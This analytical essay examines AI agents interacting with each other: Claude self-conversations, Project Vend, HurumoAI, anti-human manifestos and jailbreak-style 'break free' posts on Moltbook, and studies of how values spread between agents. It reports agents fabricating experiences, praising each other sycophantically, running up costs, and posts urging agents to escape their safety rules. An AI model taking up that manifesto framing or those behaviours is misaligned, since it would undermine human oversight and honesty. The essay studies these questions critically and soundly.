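The trained character is a likely explanation when models from the same company change from one generation to the next. The share of conversations about consciousness fell from 72 percent with Sonnet 4 to under 5 percent with Opus 4.6, though the internet had no less writing on the subject. Developers also change the training text between generations, so the drop doesn't prove that character is the cause. A cleaner test would give one base model two different characters and let each version talk to itself. If character is the cause, the two versions should settle on different topics.

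Agreeableness would explain why the talk escalates, but not why it goes to Buddhism in one model and career planning in another. An agreeable pair should amplify whatever subject it starts with, and the escalation should stop if one partner argues back. Ko and Geiping told models to debate opposite sides, and each model still drifted into its own region. That suggests models can converge on a style without agreeing on anything. Agreeableness could still be a cause of the mutual gratitude, since models arguing opposite sides can be polite and return compliments.

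If the training text is responsible, models from different companies should share some tendencies, because they learn from much of the same writing. Some evidence supports this. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found the bliss state in several companies' models, and in the self-reference experiments, descriptions of the experience were more alike across model families than descriptions of other states. But the effects in those experiments were stronger in newer and larger models, whereas newer Claude models talk about consciousness less. Running base models against themselves, before any assistant training, would help to separate the influence of the text from that of assistant training.

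All three probably contribute. Text supplies the themes, training makes a model more likely to take up some of them, and agreeableness keeps either partner from objecting. Prompts also matter. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes the bliss state as a default outcome that a different prompt can avoid.

The topics that models drift toward aren't necessarily the ones they prefer. In the discussion under the attractor-states post, one reader wondered whether GPT-5.2's conversations show that it likes engineering. Another replied with the example of a person who finishes a bowl of crisps while already full. Small habits can likewise lead a conversation somewhere that neither participant would choose on reflection. If two models ever drifted into talk of doing without people, that alone would not show that they wanted to.

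### Agents with a job to do

Language models are rarely used to talk freely with each other. Two small businesses are better examples of what agents do when they have work to do and nobody is watching.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and received reports on a shared channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In the exchange Anthropic published, the agents congratulate each other in capital letters on taking the business from nothing to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes.

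The agents kept discussing sales figures but celebrated them more and more, as expected from the feedback loop between two agents that keep praising each other. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots. As manager, Cash approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, and it eventually stopped the all-night talks with firmer prompts.

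Nothing in the Vend account suggests that the agents thought they could manage without people, and they couldn't. Staff stocked the shelves, and Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. Although the two agents had wasted a night's computing, they stopped what they were doing when a person told them to. When an employee warned that a planned contract to fix the price of onions would break a 1958 law, Cash cancelled it and apologised.

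The other business was HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff created in the summer of 2025 for his podcast. He told Scientific American that all the other co-founders and employees were AI agents. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, Ratliff asked the agents in one meeting about their weekend. An agent called Tyler claimed to have been hiking at Point Reyes, and others added hiking stories. After Ratliff logged off, the agents went on planning a company trip to the wilderness until they had used up the $30 of credit he had paid for.

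Accounts of the ending differ. R&D World traces the episode to a joke about a company offsite, counts more than 150 messages in two hours, and says Ratliff shut the agents down after the money was gone. Either way, the agents weren't bypassing a human, since nobody had told them to ask before continuing and a human boss might have enjoyed the outing they were planning.

Ratliff later limited how many turns each agent could take in a meeting, and the agents often spent them on compliments. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that agents in teams try to be "too agreeable". Excessive politeness between agents left alone together is a real problem for anyone paying to run them.

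### How often humans came up

In the excerpts Anthropic published from Claude's self-conversations and Project Vend, no AI system concludes that humans are unnecessary. Science News reports no such remark from HurumoAI, and Anthropic does not describe the idea as a common topic for any Claude model.

People do sometimes come up in these conversations. One Opus 4 instance opened by observing that the two models lacked the usual context of "responding to human needs", and asked what they should explore instead. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, the write-up of a weekend's experiments, reports that some pairs of Claudes worked out that they were in a test set-up and began greeting the human operator. A co-author's comment on the attractor-states post quotes a Claude Opus 4.5 instance that claimed at the end to have been the human participant all along.

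None of the excerpts Anthropic published contains an open declaration that people are dispensable. This is some evidence that the models didn't make one, since Anthropic published plenty of odd excerpts and such a declaration would have been striking. But the remark could still occur rarely. If one conversation in 1,000 contained it, a set of 200 would have an 82 percent chance of containing none. Sorting conversations by their main topic would also miss a passing comment, and Anthropic does not report searching its transcripts for contempt towards people.

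The free conversations could provide little evidence about how the models would act toward humans. The models had no approvals to skip and no people in their charge, so they could hardly have bypassed or opposed anyone. They also had no humans to discuss, and they spoke in the friendly tone that their training encourages. A more informative experiment would start many such conversations with one mildly dismissive remark about people and measure whether the replies become more or less dismissive.

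## What did AI agents say about humans on Moltbook?

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. As on Reddit, accounts post in topic communities (called "submolts"), comment and vote, but people may only watch. By the end of 31 January it held 44,411 posts, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Humans welcome to observe*.

The agents on Moltbook had human owners to write about, unlike the pairs of models that developers left to chat. Some accounts called for an end to humanity, and their posts made news around the world. The value of these posts as evidence depends on how common they were and who wrote them.

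### How agents post and who steers them

Moltbook agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner signs an agent up by installing Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions, then confirming the new account by email and with a post on X. The skill file includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a scheduler that wakes the agent at set intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

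The owner can steer all this without being present. A file called SOUL.md sets the agent's personality and beliefs, and an owner who writes there that the agent despises humans can expect contemptuous posts every few hours. The owner can also message the agent and tell it what to post, or bypass the agent with a script that sends text straight to Moltbook's servers under the agent's name. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that Moltbook later added a puzzle to keep people out, but people could solve it by hand.

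For the first few days, strangers could do the same. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, including the access keys for about 1.5 million agents. The database also showed that roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents, or about 88 agents per person.

The site also steers agents. Its skill file included suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today", and Li found "my human" language in 17.2 percent of posts before the site's first shutdown. One new agent wrote that "my human Magnus gave me a name", and another described working through the night while its owner slept. If we discount hostile posts that owners requested, we should do the same for affectionate ones that the site encouraged.

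### The manifestos

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extreme posts. An account named "evil" published "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called for the "total deletion" of human influence and drew 2,966 comments. The highest-scoring post in the data was "NUCLEAR WAR", with 730,718 points. The next three urged agents to awaken and break free, one of them from "Human Chains". The researchers classify all four of these top-scoring posts as social engineering, meaning attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules.

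The high scores may not reflect mass support. The data cover only 27,269 agents, and nobody can say how many agents voted for anything, because another account had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

The accounts behind these posts are suspicious too. SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote the three awakening posts. Li found that these three and a fourth account, WinWard, produced about a third of all comments in roughly the site's first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, though the comments were varied enough that several people may have been involved. Either way, scripts rather than independent agents probably produced most of the activity from the accounts that called most strongly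 for liberation.

Money was another motive. "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", which rejected the idea that agents are tools, included the name of $SHIPYARD, a cryptocurrency token that other posts were selling. Jiang and colleagues also quote an invitation to join the Church of MEOWL: "When Skynet rises, holders shall be spared." According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that were not on the site and may never have existed.

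### Counting friendly and hostile posts

Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February. They counted 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92 percent) and 646 anti-human posts (0.47 percent), a ratio of about 21 to 1. The remaining posts, roughly nine in ten, were neither.

These figures come from keyword searches. The researchers report no comparison with human labels and warn that the method may overcount or undercount. A keyword search can't distinguish a threat from a joke or a warning about threats. Zhang and colleagues say the anti-human posts were "often satirical" but give no number. False matches matter most for rare content. If the keywords wrongly flagged one ordinary post in 200, they would produce about 680 false hits, more than the whole anti-human count.

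Li's separate keyword search found anti-human content in 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown. That is close to Zhang and colleagues' figure but only weakly supports it, because Li's search terms included "obsolete" and "humans are". Those terms would also match complaints about obsolete software and posts saying "humans are wonderful".

The counts also miss many anti-human posts. On 31 January, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 5,295 posts with the text "Karma for Karma – do good not bad – AI Agents United – No more humans". 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. Zhang and colleagues' study period includes that day, but their anti-human count of 646 leaves out most or all of these posts. Adding them would raise the count to about 5,900 and lower the ratio from 21:1 to just over 2:1.

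I would not read that as a sudden collapse in goodwill towards people, since probably one person caused it in an afternoon.

### Toxic posts and one busy afternoon

Three studies sorted posts by how harmful they were, using nearly the same scale. "Edgy" means ironic or mildly provocative, "toxic" covers insults and hate, and "malicious" covers scams, theft and other abuse. Anti-human rhetoric falls under "manipulative", a level it shares with flattery, fear appeals and demands for obedience.

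| | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items sorted | 44,376 posts | 228,684 posts | 2,494,810 posts and comments |
| Data up to | 31 January | 13 February | 9 March |
| Safe | 73.0% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | not used | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |

The smallest study has the most trustworthy labels. Two people labelled a random sample of 381 posts, and after refining their guidelines they agreed fairly well on toxicity (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then matched 91.86 percent of the human labels, and the researchers used it to label the remaining posts. But the sample would contain only about five malicious posts, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy on the rarest labels.

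10a Labs also used a language model to label posts. Its staff reviewed about 400 posts and disagreed with the model most often over "manipulative", a label they warn may be applied too broadly. Zerhoudi and colleagues converted posts into lists of numbers and gave each new item the label of the most similar group among Jiang and colleagues' posts. They describe those posts as human-annotated, but GPT-5.2 had labelled nearly all of them, so its mistakes could carry over into the new labels. They also gave every label 20 reference groups, no matter how rare the label was, which may be why "malicious" came out so much higher. The apparent rise in harmful content by March could be due more to this method than to the agents.

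In Jiang and colleagues' data, unsafe posts were concentrated in opinion and politics. Technical posts were 93 percent safe, but only half of the posts expressing general viewpoints were safe, and fewer than 40 percent of the political ones. Unsafe posts were even more concentrated in time. The researchers counted 4,995 toxic, manipulative or malicious posts published between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, two-thirds of all posts in that hour.

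They suggest that crowding may have put agents into a kind of frenzy, and they note that "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" had appeared 47 minutes before the hour began. 10a Labs' timings point instead to mass posting by one operator. Hackerclaw's main flood of 4,999 "No more humans" posts arrived within one minute, at 16:06. About half an hour later, the same operator's accounts sent another 1,019 posts with hidden instructions to upvote and follow. Together, the two bursts made up about four-fifths of the hour's posts.

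That hour supplied three-fifths of the harmful posts in Jiang and colleagues' data. Without it, the harmful share falls from 18.6 to 8.8 percent. That one hour doesn't fully explain why busy hours tended to be more harmful, but it makes the frenzy hypothesis hard to support.

Hostility to people was also a minor subject among the posts that drew discussion. 10a Labs grouped 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each by topic. The largest group, with 294 posts, was about how agents can keep memories between sessions. In comparison, 51 posts were about emotional relationships between AI and humans, 20 were about human extinction and AI control, and 15 were about whether agents should ask permission. Zhang and colleagues found that 51 percent of comments were exact copies of other comments, so a high comment count may not mean that a post drew much discussion.

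### Telling agents from people by their timing

The Hackerclaw flood is easy to attribute because no ordinary agent posts 4,999 times in a minute. For less obvious cases, Li used the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent by hand will do so at odd times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap).

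Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 42 minutes and 15 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1.5. Li classifies accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

In the 12 February version of the study, 15.3 percent of the classified accounts were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent were mixed. The 7 February version gave 26.5 percent as autonomous and 36.8 percent as human-influenced. The later figures are based on more data and a minimum of five posts per account instead of three. They cover only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts, because the other 82 percent posted too rarely to classify.

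The method has no sample of accounts whose operators are known, so nobody has measured how often it is wrong. Some simple cases suggest that it counts too many agents as people. Agents may decide not to post when they wake. If an agent posts on each visit with probability p, then

CoV = √(1 − p),

so it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of 0.71 and counts as mixed.

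Unlike skipped visits, the site's own interruptions can push an agent's CoV above 1. Moltbook went offline after the security breach on 31 January. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours before and after the outage, with 20 normal gaps and one of 68 hours. Its CoV would be 1.9, and Li would count it as human-influenced, because the method discards only gaps shorter than a second. The switch to a 30-minute heartbeat on 5 February could have the same effect. An agent with ten gaps of four hours followed by 40 gaps of half an hour has a CoV of about 1.2, even though it followed the site's schedule exactly.

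Li's results for shorter periods fit this criticism. Between 7 and 10 February, after both interruptions, 39.3 percent of active accounts looked autonomous. Between 30 January and 2 February, when the manifestos were spreading, only 9.2 percent did. The overall figure of 15.3 percent may therefore be too low for the site in general, but there is still reason to suspect that humans were heavily involved when the manifestos spread.

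Li uses the shutdown as the main test of the method. When the site returned on 3 February, every owner had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9 percent overall. The 36.9 percent is left over from the earlier version of the paper, and the new version's overall figure is 54.8 percent. Elsewhere Li claims the opposite, that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people re-engaged. The earlier version also found that throwaway owner accounts and promotional content became more common as timing became more irregular. In the later version, content and ownership have almost no relation to timing. Li acknowledges that the work was done in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

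Zhang and colleagues found other evidence that people were closely involved. Activity rose and fell with business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that many owners were at their keyboards, though it could also mean that they switched their computers off at night.

### Where the hostile posts came from

Li traced six viral themes, including anti-human manifestos, to the earliest post with matching keywords. None began with a clearly autonomous account. This is limited evidence about who started them, because only four of the first posters had a usable timing record. If 15.3 percent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

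The first anti-human post in Li's search appeared at 01:01 UTC on 30 January. The account that posted it had a CoV of 0.881, which is in the mixed range. An agent that posted on about 22 percent of its scheduled visits would have the same score. The earliest post with a matching phrase may not be the source of the manifestos that later went viral.

Li nevertheless attributes the theme to people, because anti-human content fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 percent after it. In Li's account, the hostility declined because owners had to set up their access again and many didn't. That is plausible, but "my human" posts also fell by nearly three-quarters, and Li attributes that drop to an interruption in the site's topic suggestions. Spammers may also have moved on, and thousands of new accounts arrived with other interests. Agents that had been posting hostile material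 on their own would also have gone silent if their owners never logged them back in.

The timing of an account's posts can't establish who chose their message. An agent may post on a regular schedule while following instructions in its SOUL.md file to hate people. Irregular posts may come from an agent whose owner keeps typing "go and see what's new" but leaves the opinions to the model.

People clearly produced much of the anti-human material by volume, and the Hackerclaw flood is much better evidence of that than the timing study. Some agents may still have written hostile posts without any prompting. Checking this would require the SOUL.md files, the owners' messages and the server logs for those posts. A cleaner approach would be to run a private copy of the forum several times with agents that have blank personality files, and count what they write about humans. Moltbook's public record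 shows that agents will post manifestos against humanity if somebody sets them up to, but we can't tell from it how often they reach such views by themselves. Whether agents changed their views after reading the manifestos is a separate question.

### After the first weeks

Moltbook was still active in mid-February, although Li wrote that it had largely wound down by 6 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded as many as 148,897 new posts a day on 11 and 12 February, and a total of 1.3 million by 9 March. Meta also took an interest in the site.

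Despite all this activity, there was little conversation, and few agents were debating the future of humanity or anything else. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of post authors never returned to their own threads, and that about 65 percent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

The agents' behavior depended heavily on the site's instruction files. In mid-February, Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community, and the daily number of such posts there fell by 83 percent. Around 1 March, it rewrote the heartbeat checklist and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Posting fell by almost half, to about 17,600 posts a day, although the data cover only the first few days after the change. General advice had much less effect. The files had long included advice to upvote good posts, but the share of comments that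 were upvoted rose only when the checklist included an instruction to upvote them, and then only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

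## Can AI agents change each other's values?

A Moltbook manifesto could influence an agent during the current conversation, in later sessions through notes the agent saves, or through training if a developer uses a copy of the site as training data.

A shift in values within one conversation is the easiest to produce and does the least lasting harm. It also has the best evidence, because researchers can control exactly what each agent reads. Studies of shifts through saved memory or training are fewer and harder to interpret.

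### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game to test whether groups of agents would settle on a shared convention that nobody had planned. In each round, a program picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent sees the same ten letters in its own random order and chooses one without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five rounds, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points. The prompt never mentions a group, so an agent has a reason to match its next partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

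The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, and with every model the whole group still ended up using one letter. All but the oldest Llama reached agreement within about 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

Tests of single agents didn't always predict which letter a group would favor. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8 percent of the time. That is indistinguishable from chance, so a developer who tested only fresh agents would have found no bias. By their third round, agents chose M about 56 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q 45 percent of the time. Further play turned this small asymmetry into a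 strong group preference for M.

The researchers then tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always gave the letter the group had not chosen. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent with Llama 2. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

The points can't explain how one agent converted the other 47. If a share f of partners gives the new letter, an agent that switches to it earns on average

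100f − 50(1 − f),

and an agent that keeps the old letter earns

100(1 − f) − 50f.

Switching raises an agent's score only when f is above one half, so an agent that cared only about its score would ignore one rebel in 48. The rebel probably succeeded because the model was already biased towards the rebel's letter. Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned their less favoured letter with no rebels present. If this carries over to more serious habits, a few committed agents would be most dangerous when they promote a habit the model is already biased towards.

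This result may not carry over to values. An agent loses nothing by switching from Q to M, and the game rewards it for matching other agents. But asking a person before deleting files has a purpose that doesn't depend on what other agents do.

### Passing a value along

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) came closer to measuring values. It used ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire about what people care about. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value. The agent being tested answered after reading replies from five other agents, some of which the researchers had prompted to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible.

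Their measure of how one agent responds is the slope β in

y = βx̄ + c,

where x̄ is the average score of the replies the agent reads, y is the score of its own reply, and c is a constant. An agent with a β of 0 ignores its peers, and one with a β of 1 moves point for point with them. Averaged over the 56 values, β was 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If the peers' average fell by four points, Llama's score would drop by about 1.3 points and Gemma's by about 2.4.

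The other measure, system susceptibility, captures how far a change spreads. The researchers push one agent, measure how far the scores of the agents at the end of the network move on average, and divide that movement by the size of the push. If a push of five points moves the final scores by an average of one point, the result is 0.2. The measure counts movement in either direction as positive, so it doesn't show which way the scores moved.

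In one test, Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, with each agent reading everyone in the previous layer. They shifted the agents' values only in the first layer. A value with a β of 0.28 soon returned to normal, while one with a β of 0.98 stayed displaced. The equation predicts this because each layer passes on a fraction β of the shift it receives. After three more layers, about 2 percent of the shift would remain for the first value and 94 percent for the second.

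The equation also implies that a group in which β is below one goes back to a resting point when the pushing stops. An agent that never stops pushing can move that point. Suppose a group would rest at 8 out of 10 on some value, and then one in five of the peers that each agent reads insists on 0 forever. The other agents settle where

y = β(0.8y + 0.2 × 0) + c.

They end up at about 6.2 with a β of 0.6 and about 7.4 with a β of 0.3. These are rough estimates because they assume that slopes from a controlled test hold over a long exchange. But they suggest that mutual influence wouldn't turn a friendly group hostile unless some agent was already hostile and stayed that way.

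Some values moved much more easily than others. Peers influenced Qwen3-8B most on preserving its public image, being influential and detachment, and least on true friendship, self-discipline and social power. Values concerned with other people's welfare had the lowest average β of any broad group, at 0.45. That is somewhat reassuring, although a four-point fall in peers' scores would still lower an agent's score by 1.8 points.

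Agents also moved further when their peers supported a position in varied ways than when they all wrote much the same thing. The researchers created this variety only by giving the peers different background prompts, so a few copies of one model with different job descriptions might seem like independent sources.

In a more realistic test, one agent planned a piece of writing, another drafted it and a third revised it. The researchers gave a value-laden instruction only to the planner, and its influence on the final text was almost undiminished. This shows that instructions pass between agents with little loss, but not that the drafter adopted the value, because a drafter's job is to follow the plan.

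### Which models kept their positions

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents, all running on the same model, argued about subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each agent received a one-sentence persona. Five were committed supporters, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, and five were committed opponents. In each round, every agent read the others' latest statements, wrote its own, and rated six claims about subsidies from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the ratings into a position between −1 (against) and +1 (in favour). In a control version, agents rated the claims 20 times without reading or writing any statements.

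| Model | Average move with discussion | Average move without it | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept their positions, and Sonnet 5 partly kept its own. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 abandoned theirs. "Abandoned" is a strong word for GPT-5.6 Sol, since nine in ten of its agents only became more moderate.

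It fits Opus 5 better, but about half of its agents' movement also happened when they had nobody to talk to. Only 20 percent of the agents crossed to the opposite side. Another 20 percent left their own side but probably ended up exactly at the midpoint.

The no-discussion control matters even more in a version with milder personas. The standard deviation of opinion among Opus 5 agents shrank from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it, so persuasion does not appear to explain the convergence. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it grew from 0.47 to 0.60 without discussion. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 "polarizes outright" when the researchers assign agents to rival groups, but the spread in that condition was 0.58, no wider than it became without discussion.

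The agents gave up roles assigned by a prompt, and their move to the middle may just be the model returning to its usual even-handedness. An agent told by its owner to despise humans might soften in the same way if the model is friendly by default. None of the groups that the study started with neutral personas split into camps. These results come from three to five runs per model on two economic policies. Each group used only one model, so the results don't show what happens when models that differ in how easily they change position interact.

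### Weeks of contact on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest test of whether influence lasts from one session to the next. The two main studies used public posts rather than the agents' saved notes. An agent's posts can change because its owner rewrote its personality file or the site changed its checklist, and neither is influence between agents.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they drift away from their stated personas. It measured drift by scoring the similarity between each agent's self-description and its posts and comments. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh.

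That is a small decline from a very low starting point. When the researchers randomly paired self-descriptions with other agents' posts and comments, the median similarity was 0.491. So even on the first day, the agents' writing matched their own personas hardly better than it matched another agent's.

Feng and colleagues found a larger drop after an agent's most upvoted post. Across 9,214 agents, the average similarity between an agent's posts and its persona fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and 71 percent of the agents declined. They attribute this to social reward. But the comparison has no control, such as the same calculation around a randomly chosen post, and a rise in crypto-minting messages is another likely cause. More than half of all posts in the data were lines of code for minting a crypto token, and a third of all posts were minting messages from a single day,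 9 February. If ordinary posts scored 0.4 and minting messages 0.1, an agent that went from one minting message in five posts to one in two would drop from 0.34 to 0.25, whether or not anybody had upvoted it.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. (Ning Li, who studied the timing of Moltbook accounts, was not part of this team.) Their data included about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments by nearly 39,000 authors, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts and found that agents drifted modestly, but in no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

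They also tested whether agents influence each other through votes or by reading each other's posts. For votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and checked whether its next ten posts moved towards the highest-scoring ones. The result was almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. For reading, they compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts moved no closer to the one it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

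Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Feng and colleagues measured how far an agent was from its own self-description, while Li and colleagues measured whether it moved closer to other agents or to what they rewarded. An agent can stop writing about its declared interest in marine biology and start minting tokens without learning anything from other agents. The two studies do conflict on votes, where the study with shuffled scores is more convincing.

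Still, the tests by Li and colleagues could miss some influence. They compare an agent's 20 posts before a comment with its 20 posts after, so they only work for agents with at least 40 posts, and the average agent in the MoltNet data wrote seven. The most prolific accounts include spammers and scripts, which are the least likely to respond to comments. The method is also better at detecting a change of subject than a change of opinion. An agent that went from praising its human to calling its human unnecessary would still be writing about its human, so its score might barely change.

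The researchers also planted 45 posts asking which users or posts were influential, to check whether the agents had formed any shared memory. The Decoder reports that only 15 got comments and only five of those mentioned a user or post, usually one that was invalid or didn't exist. The agents apparently had no shared idea of leaders or texts, which a movement would need.

### Whether negativity spreads

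Hostility could spread through a thread even if it has no lasting effect. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used software to label 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral ones. Of the replies to negative items, 53 percent were neutral, 30 percent negative and 17 percent positive. The researchers conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity.

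Their own control suggests a different reading. When they shuffled the labels on the replies, so that a reply's tone was unrelated to what it answered, 54 percent of the replies to negative items were still neutral. Agents reply neutrally about half the time whatever they are answering. But a negative item raises the share of negative replies from 20 to 30 percent, at the expense of positive ones, so some negativity does spread.

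Negativity doesn't spread far, though. Negative posts get an average of 1.54 comments, and 30 percent of those are negative, so each negative post leads to fewer than 0.5 negative comments. Comments seldom get replies, so the chain soon ends. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with open hostility between agents, which made up 3.6 percent of comments under calm posts and 13.7 percent under hostile ones. However, a heated topic could produce both the hostile post and the hostile comments.

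Tone is also a poor guide to opinions about people. An agent could write cheerfully that humans are no longer needed, and the software might label the post positive.

### Training on what agents wrote

Influence through training would last longest. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by training it further on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on an equal number of items from Reddit, most of them written by people.

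They tried light, medium and heavy training, from one pass through the text to three. Afterwards they measured truthfulness as the percentage of questions on which the model picked the one true answer over common falsehoods. They also asked it open-ended questions designed to test whether training has made a model broadly harmful, and had another language model rate the answers for alignment on a scale up to 100.

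| Further training | Truthfulness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Training on Moltbook nearly halved truthfulness, but training on Reddit reduced it about as much. After heavy training, the Moltbook model scored 2.7 points lower than the Reddit model, a difference of only about 22 of the test's 817 questions, which could easily be chance. Moltbook had no clear effect on alignment scores. The lowest score came from a model trained on Reddit, the margins of error are wide, and the model with the most Moltbook training was almost back to its starting score.

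The most likely explanation is that a model trained on forum posts learns to write in that style, whoever wrote the posts. Brach and colleagues included a comparison with human text, which Wang and colleagues lacked when they found that closed groups of agents became less truthful. But Brach and colleagues trained for only one generation, and the closed-loop argument is about losses that build up over many.

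The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of training on text chosen for its hostility. Calls for an end to humanity were a tiny share of Moltbook posts, and people helped produce many of them. The model mostly learned from introductions, crypto promotion and musings about memory. But the manifestos ranked near the top by upvotes, so a developer who accidentally kept only the most upvoted posts might get a different result.

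### Do agents move each other against humans?

These studies show that agents can shift each other's views and values, at least within a conversation, and that the size of the shift depends heavily on the model. None of them shows agents turning each other against humans. The shifts followed either the direction the researchers pushed or the model's existing leanings. In the policy debates, the most easily swayed models drifted towards the middle. Concern for other people was harder to shift than most other values in the value tests.

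The studies also barely tested whether agents come to see humans as unnecessary. The naming game was about letters, and the debates were about cars and working hours. The Schwartz values describe what people want from life, and an agent could endorse benevolence while thinking that an AI should be in charge of it. The closest measure is the alignment scores in the training experiment, which were no worse after training on Moltbook than after training on Reddit.

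A version of the naming game could test the question directly. Researchers would give 24 agents a shared job and a rule that a person must approve risky steps. Once the agents reliably asked for approval, the researchers would add agents that never ask and count how many it takes to make the rest stop asking. They would then start with a careless group and add agents that always ask. If a handful of careless agents could convert a careful group, but it took a majority of careful agents to convert a careless group, contact between agents would tend to weaken human control even if none of them was hostile to people.

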